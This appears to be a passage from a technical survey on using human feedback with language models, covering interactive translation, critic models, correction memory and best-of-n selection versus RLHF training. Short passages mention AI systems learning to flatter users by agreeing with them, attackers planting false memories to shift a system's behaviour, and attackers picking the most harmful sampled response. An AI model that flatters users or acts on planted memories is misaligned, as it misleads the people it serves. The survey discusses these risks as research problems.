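The system can also respond to single letters. When the translator types "l", it suggests "levels", the most probable word that begins with that letter.

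Knowles and Koehn tested the method by simulating a translator typing existing human translations. The neural system predicted 61.6% of the words correctly, compared with 43.3% for an older system whose ordinary translations had the same BLEU score. The difference was largest just after a mistake, when the neural system got the next word right 55.9% of the time and the older one 28.6%. The older system searched for the translator's words among translations it had already considered, so an unexpected word could leave it without a good match. These figures probably understate how useful the suggestions were, because about a fifth of the neural system's wrong predictions were synonyms that a real translator might have accepted.

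Other systems let people correct a sentence in any order. With *QuickEdit* (2017), the user crosses out a few unwanted words and the model rewrites the sentence. In *Segment-Based Interactive Machine Translation for Pre-trained Models* (2024), the user marks the parts that are right and the system fills the gaps. Filling gaps is harder than continuing a sentence because the new words must also fit the text after them. The pretrained models in that study had trouble doing this, and a model trained from scratch saved more keystrokes.

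### Effects on time and effort

Better predictions save time only if reading them takes less time than typing. Professional translators were often slower with the early interactive systems than when they edited a finished machine translation. With neural systems, some become faster and others slower.

More recent tools combine suggestions with other kinds of help. *IntelliCAT* (2021) marks words that are probably wrong, suggests replacements and shows which source words they correspond to. Nine people translated with three interfaces. They took an average of 1,179 seconds without machine translation, 688 seconds when editing plain machine output and 556 seconds with all the features, 19% less than with plain output.

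*Synslator* (2023) reports a longer trial in a more realistic setting. Ten professional translators translated 213,976 words of Chinese–English technology texts over three weeks. Those who had the interactive features completed 13% more words per hour than those who edited fixed drafts. The groups were small, so differences in individual speed could account for some of this.

The effort of correcting a system's output matters, as well as the time it takes. *TranslationCorrect* (Wasti, Hung and colleagues, 2025) combines machine translation with predicted errors and, optionally, a language model's explanation of each error. Compared with traditional annotation methods, people in the user study worked more efficiently, were more satisfied, and found the task easier, as measured by a standard workload questionnaire. The tool also saves the corrections in a form developers can use for training.

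### Models that correct drafts

Automatic post-editing uses saved corrections to train a feedback model that outputs text instead of a score. Each training example contains a source sentence, a machine translation and a person's corrected version. Given a source sentence and a new draft translation, the model generates a corrected version. This lets the system reuse human edits without changing the original translation model. It can also fix errors that appear in every candidate, which selecting among the candidates can't do.

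As drafts get better, the model has fewer errors to fix and more chances to spoil something that was right. One test suggests that the benefit can be small. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used Aligner, a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites chatbot answers, on answers from five Llama models. GPT-4 preferred the rewritten answers only 47% of the time, with ties counted as half.

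### Revising from a written comment

A comment such as "mention the price in the first sentence" gives the system more information than a low score. The system puts the request, the draft and the comment into a new prompt, and the reference model writes a revision. The user can then comment again.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) collected human comments on a model's output, which often described what a better version would look like. The model wrote several revisions from each comment, and a language model then judged which one best incorporated the comment. This is a form of best-of-n in which the selection criterion is a person's comment. The researchers used the selected revisions for fine-tuning, which the next section covers.

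People can't comment on every draft, so other researchers train a second model, called a critic, to do it. Yu and colleagues consider a critique useful if it leads to a better revision. In their method, RCO, the critic writes four critiques of each draft. The original model writes five revisions from each critique, and a judge compares every revision with the draft. The critique's utility is the fraction of revisions judged better than the draft, with ties counted as half, so three wins, one tie and one loss give 0.7. RCO then trains the critic toward the tilted distribution over critiques, with this utility as the reward.

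When a model revised its draft using feedback from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 critic trained this way, GPT-4 preferred the revision to the draft 84.3% of the time, compared with 75.8% for the same critic before training and 72.6% without a critic. The table shows the average accuracy of the five Llama models on questions with checkable answers. GPQA-Diamond is a set of very difficult science questions with four options each.

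| Test | First answer | Revised without a critic | Untrained critic | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 42.1 | 54.4 | 58.1 | 71.0 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 17.1 | 22.9 | 25.4 | 32.3 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 35.8 | 37.2 | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 49.1 | 52.4 | 54.3 | 59.6 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 27.7 | 29.6 | 25.5 | 30.1 |

Some of the models that wrote the answers were older and weaker than the critic, so the critic may have helped partly by solving the problem itself and passing on the answer.

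People also compared the revisions for 200 prompts. They preferred those based on the trained critic's critiques 49% of the time and those based on the untrained critic's 26.5%, with the rest tied. The untrained critic did slightly better only on question answering (42.5% against 37.5%), though with only 40 prompts this could be chance.

The human evaluation also included a critic trained on a judge's preferences between critiques. People preferred RCO's critiques to this critic's by only 38% to 29.5%, but they preferred the revisions that came from RCO's critiques by 47.5% to 27%. The other critic's analysis was often more thorough, but its suggestions were vaguer. A developer who asks people only which critique they like may therefore choose the less useful critic.

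### Matching the critic to the writer

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) had a judge read the request, draft, critique and revision together, because the model might have improved the text even without a useful critique. The critic gets a high reward if it identifies a real weakness, the writing model follows its advice and that weakness improves.

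To measure the effect of the critique itself, researchers gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model different kinds of feedback on the same drafts. The drafts averaged 72.33 points on WritingBench, a test in which a language model scores creative and practical writing.

| Feedback on the draft | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to revise | 0.97 |
| A generic critique | 1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | 0.55 |
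| A critique from an untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| A critique from a critic rewarded for good critiques | 1.90 |
| A critique from a critic rewarded for better revisions | 2.11 |
| A critique from a critic trained with the full reward | 2.78 |

All three trained critics, with 8 billion parameters each, were more useful than the untrained critic with 120 billion. Revising without any critique would have produced about a third of the largest improvement. Revising with a critique of another text produced the smallest gain, so the rest of the improvement depended on what the critique said about the draft.

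Kim and colleagues also found that larger critics wrote critiques that looked better but did not reliably lead to better revisions. Larger writing models made better use of the same critique. Because a critique helps only if the writer can act on it, the researchers trained the critic and the writer in alternation for three rounds, so that the critic could adapt as the writer improved. In a blind comparison on 50 writing prompts, a majority of three students preferred the resulting writer to one trained with a fixed critic on 36 prompts, preferred the other writer on 5 and judged the two tied on 8, with no majority on the remaining prompt. This comparison was between trained writers, so it doesn't measure how much the critic helps when the writer's weights stay fixed.

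### When a model criticises its own work

When a model criticises its own draft, the critique contains only what the model could already have worked out from the request. It can still help, because the model gets more computation and a complete draft to check. An arithmetic error, for example, is easier to find in a finished draft than to avoid while writing. But if the model believes that a treaty dates from 1848 when the correct year is 1849, rereading the sentence won't reveal the mistake.

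The results above fit this explanation. Revising without a critic raised accuracy by 12 points on school mathematics but by only 2 on GPQA-Diamond, where many questions require specialist knowledge. Even with the trained critic, accuracy on GPQA-Diamond was only about five points above the 25% expected from guessing.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of written feedback, concludes that self-criticism can't supply missing knowledge. It cites evidence that self-criticism also works badly when the critic has the same blind spots as the writer, particularly in small models. Debate among several copies of a model doesn't reliably solve the problem, because copies with the same biases tend to agree.

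Search results, test runs and other tools can provide new information, but the model still has to interpret it correctly. Tayal and colleagues point out that a model may receive an accurate error message and attribute the error to the wrong part of its program. Tools can't settle matters of taste or purpose. A user's comment that "my manager has already read the background" may help more than a long critique from a model that has no information about the reader.

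### Remembering earlier corrections

Users don't want to repeat the same correction. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues introduced a simple form of memory in *MemPrompt* (2022). They give the example of GPT-3 misreading the question "What word is similar to good?" as a request for a word that sounds similar. The system handles such a mistake in four steps:

1. It answers the question and states how it understood the task.
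2. The user comments that "similar" means similar in meaning.
3. The system stores the question together with the comment.
4. When a similar question arrives, it retrieves the comment and adds it to the prompt.

Because the system states its interpretation, the user can spot a misunderstanding without knowing the right answer. The correction takes effect immediately, without changing GPT-3's weights. In tests on word questions and ethical judgements, accuracy rose substantially as the memory grew, but the users in these tests were also simulated.

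Later systems differ mainly in what they store. Tayal and colleagues distinguish raw records, general rules and reusable skills. Reflexion stores written reflections on earlier attempts, while ExpeL compares successes with failures and extracts rules from them. PersonaAgent (2025) condenses information about a user into a prompt. EXACT stores past requests with their attributes, and ID-TAP stores the results of past comparisons. For a new request, ID-TAP starts from the results for similar past requests, but limits their combined weight to that of one past request so that old choices can't overwhelm new ones.

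Mao and colleagues compared ID-TAP with no history and with its full memory. The memory raised the score from 0.764 to 0.783 on one writing dataset and from 0.647 to 0.664 on another, but made no difference on a third dataset. Most of the benefit therefore came from the ten new comparisons for each request.

Retrieval can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. *EXACT* always uses the most similar past request, even if none is very similar. For one person with eight stored requests, it matched all ten test requests to two of the eight. When the best match is poor, a system could ask the user or apply no preference.

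### Wrong and outdated feedback

A mistaken correction can affect many responses, rather than just one, if the system stores it. If a user "corrects" an accurate date, a memory like MemPrompt's will bring back the wrong date whenever the subject comes up. Tayal and colleagues warn that attackers can plant false memories that gradually change a system's behaviour over later sessions.

Feedback can also become outdated. A beginning programmer may want every line explained in January and find this tiresome by June. None of the three methods that learn from choices gives recent choices more weight. T-POP retrains on the whole history, and Qu and colleagues leave long-term changes in taste to future work. Mao and colleagues assume that preferences stay stable over short periods. If the same request appears several times, EXACT keeps the attributes that best explained any single choice, even if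 that choice is the oldest. Giving old choices less weight would help with changing tastes, but the system would also lose lasting preferences that the user rarely has reason to repeat.

A memory that people can read is easier to correct. A user who finds "formal, concise" attached to a past request can delete that description, but can't read preferences from the weights of T-POP's reward model.

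### Privacy and flattery

Because *EXACT* stores its memory in readable form, a leak would reveal more about the user. The memory includes past requests, which may mention an illness or a dispute at work, and attributes, some of which describe values as well as style. The paper acknowledges that preferences may correlate with sensitive characteristics, and it recommends consent, secure storage, minimal data collection and letting users opt out. Storing the memory on the user's device would protect only part of it, because a remote model would still receive whatever the system adds to the prompt.

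Learning from a user's choices can also teach a system to flatter. People may prefer an answer that praises their plan to one that finds a flaw in it, and a reward model trained only on their choices can't separate a liking for the style from a liking for the agreement. Chai's experiment raised a similar problem with engagement, and Fein and colleagues found that a reward model's bias toward agreeing with the user was hard to remove. A personal reward model may be more vulnerable because no one else's judgements balance the user's.

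The existing tests would hardly detect this. Qu and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge how well a response fitted the requested style, "not general quality". Their question sets included TruthfulQA, but they scored those answers for style rather than truth, so a false but uplifting answer could count as a success.

As a safeguard, a developer can let personal feedback control only some aspects of a response. A fixed list of attributes, like the one in *EXACT*, can include "concise" and "formal" but leave out "agrees with me". A separate feedback model can check accuracy and safety for all users and reject any response that falls below a threshold like LaMDA's, however much the user might like it. Permitted attributes may still allow flattery, since a response can be "empathetic" by leaving out bad news.

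## Training on the same feedback, and how decoding compares with RLHF

Decoding methods repeat their computation for every request, while training on the same judgements does most of the computation once. RLHF is only one way to train on those judgements.

### Imitating well-rated responses

The simplest alternative is to discard the badly rated responses and fine-tune the model on the rest. For each well-rated response y to a prompt x, the loss is

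−log π(y|x)

where π is the model in training. This is the ordinary loss for language models, so it needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. As Fernandes and colleagues describe, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002, an older model, on human demonstrations and on outputs that had received the highest possible rating.

In the three-response example from the first section, the reference model generates A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Suppose that people rate A good 10% of the time, B 50% and C 90%. Then 24% of all responses get a good rating, and of these, 29% are A, 52% are B and 19% are C. A model that perfectly imitates the responses rated good generates C 19% of the time. After a second round, with new responses and ratings, it would generate C 37% of the time.

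A model trained by imitation learns nothing from the bad responses. Glaese and colleagues (2022) compared imitation with reinforcement learning for a dialogue model that had to follow a set of rules. People preferred the model trained by reinforcement learning, which also broke the rules less often. Later systems, including Llama 2, kept the imitation loss but used a reward model to choose the examples, so the model learns to imitate the outputs of best-of-n sampling.

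### Predicting the feedback or conditioning on it

A model can also learn from bad responses by predicting the feedback f together with the text. The loss is

−log π(y, f | x) = −log π(y|x) − log π(f | x, y)

The first term on the right trains the model to write the response, and the second trains it to predict how people will react. Some researchers use only the second term. In a 2017 experiment by Li and colleagues, for example, people replied to a question-answering system with praise, criticism, hints or the correct answer, and the system learned to predict these replies. To predict "No, it's in Paris", a model has to learn where the thing it was asked about is, and it can then use that knowledge in its own answers.

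DIRECTOR and LaMDA learn both tasks and use the predictions at decoding time. Fernandes and colleagues also put DPO in this category. DPO learns from rankings of responses and has become a standard method of preference training.

Another option is to give the model the feedback as part of its input, with the loss

−log π(y | f, x)

During training, the model sees good responses labelled as good and bad ones labelled as bad. At generation, the developer asks for a good one. By Bayes' rule, a perfectly trained model then samples from

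π(y | good, x) ∝ π(y|x) · P(good | x, y)

In the example above, conditioning gives A, B and C the same 29%, 52% and 19% as imitation. Its advantage is that the model also learns what the label means from the bad responses. If the chance of a good rating is proportional to exp(r/β), conditioning on a good rating gives the tilted distribution. But the model needs enough examples with the requested label, so asking for a rating that almost no training text received may not work.

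In 2023, Korbak and colleagues used conditioning in pretraining, the first stage of training, with a feedback model that rated texts for toxicity. Their model wrote less toxic text than one trained normally. Methods such as PARM use a similar idea to balance several goals, taking the desired weight of each as input.

### Training on revisions made from comments

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the best of the summaries that it had revised in response to people's comments. The loss for the chosen revision is

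−log π(revision | x)

The model learns to write the improved version directly, because the input includes neither the first draft nor the comment. Learning from comments and comparisons together gave better summaries than learning from either alone.

This method can teach the model things that choosing among its own drafts can't, because a comment may contain information that none of the drafts do. But it needs a person to write each comment. More recent methods, such as RCO, train a critic to write them instead.

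### Distilling best-of-n into a single response

Best-of-n distillation trains a model so that one response from it resembles the best of n from the reference model. The exact target is

π_best(y|x) = P(score ≤ r(x,y))ⁿ − P(score < r(x,y))ⁿ

where the probabilities refer to a fresh response from the reference model and no two different responses have the same score. For response B in the example, with n = 4, this is 0.95⁴ − 0.70⁴, or 57%.

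Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, combine two ways of measuring the distance to this target:

(1 − w) · KL(π_best ‖ π) + w · KL(π ‖ π_best)

The forward divergence, on the left, is large when the new model misses responses that best-of-n would return. Minimising it means imitating the selected responses. The backward divergence, on the right, is large when the new model generates responses that best-of-n would rarely return. Minimising it is a form of RLHF with the reward log u, where u is the response's rank, as in the earlier analysis of best-of-n.

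In a summarisation test with n = 8, using only the forward divergence raised the ranks of the new model's responses least. Weighting the forward and backward divergences equally reduced both and raised the ranks about as much as using the backward divergence alone.

A large n would require a lot of computation during training, but repeated rounds of distillation with a small n can replace it. The best of two responses from a best-of-2 system is the best of four from the original model, so ten perfect rounds of best-of-2 distillation would reproduce best-of-1,024. The practical version, J-BOND, generates only three responses per prompt: one from the model in training and two from an "anchor", a slowly updated average of that model's earlier versions. The model is trained to imitate the better of the two anchor responses. Its own response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both of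 them and 0 otherwise. A response that scores higher than half of the anchor's responses has a rank of 0.5. It falls below both anchor responses a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log(16)/4 = log 0.5, the logarithm of its rank. *Faster WIND* (2024) proposes a faster way to run repeated distillation.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, also use the worst of the n responses. Under best-of-n, the log-probability of the best response rises relative to that of the worst by an average of

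(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8, this is 18.15. The loss is a weighted sum of the imitation loss on the best response and

( log[π(best)/π(worst)] − log[π_ref(best)/π_ref(worst)] − 18.15 )²

With the squared term alone, a model can widen the gap by making both responses less probable, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. The lost probability must then shift to other responses, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to shift to very long ones. The imitation term prevents this by keeping the best response probable.

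*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) minimises the backward divergence with PPO. The method estimates each response's rank in advance from a fixed set of samples, so increasing n requires no more samples. In one test, generating 32 samples per prompt took about ten minutes on a single graphics processor, and the results were competitive.

### How much of the gain survives

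In the BoNBoN experiments, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the best and worst of eight responses reached a win rate of about 85% against the reference model. Best-of-8 would reach 88.9% by the formula n/(n + 1), so the trained model achieved about nine-tenths of best-of-8's gain over 50%. Training the model only to imitate the best responses gave a marginal improvement. DPO and a related method could match the 85%, but only with much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average length of responses.

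The result is less impressive than it looks because the same reward model labelled the training data and judged the responses. Distillation could therefore copy that model's errors without lowering the win rate.

Amini and colleagues used a separate, larger reward model to judge summaries. Ordinary best-of-100 scored highest at every temperature they tested, and their distilled model came closest to it. The distilled model clearly beat standard PPO at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 but was about equal to it at 0.75 and 1. BoNBoN did much worse here than in its developers' own tests, and at high temperatures its average reward was about the same as the reference model's or lower. How much of the gain distillation keeps therefore depends heavily on the setup.

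For one Reddit post, the reference model's summary had a reward of 3.08, PPO's 4.59, the distilled model's 6.79 and best-of-100's 9.18. The distilled model kept about 60% of best-of-100's improvement over the reference model, though one post is weak evidence about the average.

Part of the loss may come from the rank estimates. Amini and colleagues used 200 samples per prompt, and a third of the responses that best-of-100 returns would rank above all 200. The researchers couldn't use the samples to rank these top responses against each other, so they fitted a smooth curve to fill in the ranks.

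Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma model. At equal KL divergence, it reached higher rewards than a standard reinforcement learning method did at any of four penalty strengths. Google also used J-BOND to train Gemma 1.1 and several related models. Sessa and colleagues see it as an advantage that J-BOND keeps raising the reward without a fixed penalty strength. But continued training has the same effect as raising n, so a developer still has to decide when to stop to avoid over-optimisation.

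*Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, a theoretical comparison by Seamus, Raman and colleagues, suggests that neither fine-tuning on good outputs nor training a reward model for best-of-n is always better. They compare the two on a simplified task, generating strings of bits. If the set of models that training can produce includes a correct one, fine-tuning learns faster because its rate of convergence depends more favorably on response length. If the set doesn't include a correct model, which method learns faster depends on how the set falls short.

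### Training a model for later selection

A model that will be used with best-of-n needs different training from one that will give a single response. Suppose a steady model's responses always beat 75% of a reference model's, while an uneven model's responses beat 50% half of the time and 95% the other half. For single responses, the steady model has the higher win rate, 75% compared with 72.5%. But if all three models use best-of-4, the steady model beats the reference model only 32% of the time (0.75⁴), while the uneven one wins 77% of the time because at least one of its four responses is usually excellent.

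Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, train for this situation. Their objective is the win rate after selection, minus the usual KL penalty:

P(selected response from π beats selected response from π_ref) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

They prove that the solution is always that of a standard RLHF problem with a transformed reward. Their method has three steps:

1. Replace each reward with its rank u among 100 responses from the reference model to the same prompt.
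2. Transform the rank. For best-of-4, e^(10u) works almost as well as the best transformation they found.
3. Train with PPO on the transformed reward.

The transformation reverses which improvements distillation rewards most. With log u as the reward, raising a response's rank from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 15 times as much reward as raising it from 0.9 to 1, so training mainly removes bad responses. With e^(10u), going from 0.9 to 1 adds 96 times as much reward as going from 0.1 to 0.5. This emphasis on the best responses makes sense if selection will remove the bad ones anyway.

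For safety, the researchers consider the opposite case, in which an attacker draws several responses and uses the most harmful one. The reward −e^(−10u) then gives the most weight to the worst responses.

In tests with a small version of PaLM 2, training for best-of-4 raised the win rate after selection by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and up to 8% for summaries, compared with the best alternative at similar KL divergence. The alternatives included standard PPO, BOND and BoNBoN. Against an attacker who picks the worst response, the gain was up to 5%. A larger PaLM 2 model judged the responses, and it agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time, so people might not notice the smaller gains. Models trained for best-of-2 or best-of-4 also did better than the alternatives with 32 samples, so a developer doesn't have to know exactly how many samples will be used.

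Such training is wasteful because it draws n responses for every update. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes using BOND to train a second model that imitates the selected responses with less computation.

### Practical differences between decoding and training

| | Selecting at decoding time | Training the model |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Repeated for every reply | Mostly done once, in advance |
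| Delay | Longer, though candidates can run in parallel | None added |
| Access | Samples are enough for best-of-n | Weights, or a provider that offers fine-tuning |
| New goal | Replace the reward model | Train the model again |
| Rare responses | At most n times as probable with best-of-n | Can become much more probable over many steps |

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) gives the ease of changing the goal as one of the main arguments for selection. However, a new reward model still takes computation to train and usually needs new human judgements. Decoding with several reward models or adjustable weights avoids both requirements, as long as the new goal is a different balance of old goals.

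Faria and Smith point out another advantage of decoding. Training fits one set of weights to all prompts, so it may approximate the tilted distribution well on average but badly for a particular prompt. A sampler works on one prompt at a time and can use more computation on prompts that need it.

Training can move further from the reference model's usual responses than selection can, but reinforcement learning also learns from the model's own samples, so it can't reinforce a good response that never comes up. Human demonstrations and revisions based on comments can supply such responses. Training can also make a model forget other skills, whereas a developer can turn selection off and have the original model back.

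### When training becomes cheaper

By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that is 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations per token, or 8 × 10¹² for a reply of 500 tokens. Best-of-16 then costs:

- 1.28 × 10¹⁴ operations to generate 16 replies
- 1.28 × 10¹⁴ operations to score them with a reward model of the same size

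Subtracting the one reply that the model would have generated anyway leaves about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ extra operations. Faria and Smith estimate that DPO training of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, on 271,000 preference pairs, took about 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations. Dividing one by the other gives

1.75 × 10¹⁹ / (2.5 × 10¹⁴) = 70,000 replies

A service with 10,000 users who each ask seven questions a day would reach this number in one day, but a researcher who needs answers to a few thousand prompts would never reach it.

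The break-even point depends strongly on how the system selects replies. With best-of-4 and a scorer of 0.8 billion parameters, the extra computation falls to 2.7 × 10¹³ operations per reply, and the break-even point rises to about 640,000 replies. The size of the language model matters less, because a model ten times as large needs about ten times as much computation for both training and selection if the scorer grows with it.

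The calculation leaves out several things that make selection more expensive. Best-of-n requires training a reward model, which DPO doesn't need. Generating text also tends to use hardware less efficiently than training does, because the model produces one token at a time, so the same number of operations tends to cost more. Processing the prompt can take more computation than processing the replies. If the scorer rereads a 5,000-token document for each of 16 candidates, this alone takes 1.3 × 10¹⁵ operations, five times the total above. Storing the calculations for the shared prompt avoids most of that.

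The calculation also understates what training requires. Developers often train several times to find good settings, and they have to train again when the goal or the underlying model changes. Human judgements cost money for both training and decoding. Most importantly, the calculation doesn't show that the two systems would be equally good, and in Faria and Smith's tests best-of-n did much worse than the DPO model with majority voting.

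Distillation combines features of both routes. Gui and colleagues drew eight responses for each training prompt, so they ran best-of-8 only once per prompt.

### Selection after RLHF

Developers can also combine both routes by selecting among responses from a model already trained on preferences. In the idealised case where rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gains in score add up in full. Faria and Smith show that tilting then raises the average by σ²/β and leaves the spread unchanged. With σ = 1 and β = 1, training would add 1 point and best-of-16 a further 1.77, the same gain it would give without training.

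Gains in win rate can't add up in this way because a win rate can't exceed 100%. A perfect distillation of best-of-4 wins 80% of comparisons with the reference model, 30 points above the 50% baseline. Selecting the best of four responses from the distilled model is equivalent to best-of-16, which wins 94%, so the second step adds only 14 points.

In practice, the gains from combining RLHF with feedback at decoding time may be even smaller. Reinforcement learning often makes responses less varied, which leaves less to choose from, and a second round of optimisation against the same reward model exploits the same errors. WebGPT gained little from combining reinforcement learning with selection. In GopherCite, the combined gain on ELI5 questions was nearly the sum of the separate gains, but on Natural Questions the combination did no better than selection alone. In DeAL, adding guidance at decoding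 time to a model trained with RLHF made its responses harmless more often but no more helpful.

Newer models still benefit from selection. In the tests described earlier, it improved the responses of Command A and of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences. Language models judged the responses in both cases, so neither result shows how much people would notice the improvement.

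Faria and Smith report larger gains in mathematics. With the same Llama model, QAlign raised accuracy over a single response by 35% on GSM8K and 98% on GSM-Symbolic. But the reward model was trained on correct solutions rather than preferences, and majority voting did as well on GSM-Symbolic. Voting also reduces the benefit of preference training. With 1,024 votes per question, the Tülu 3 model trained with DPO averaged only about three points higher than the version without it.

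Selection after RLHF therefore usually helps, but often less than it would for a model without RLHF. In InfAlign, models trained for selection gained more from it, which suggests that the smaller gain is partly due to training models for single responses.
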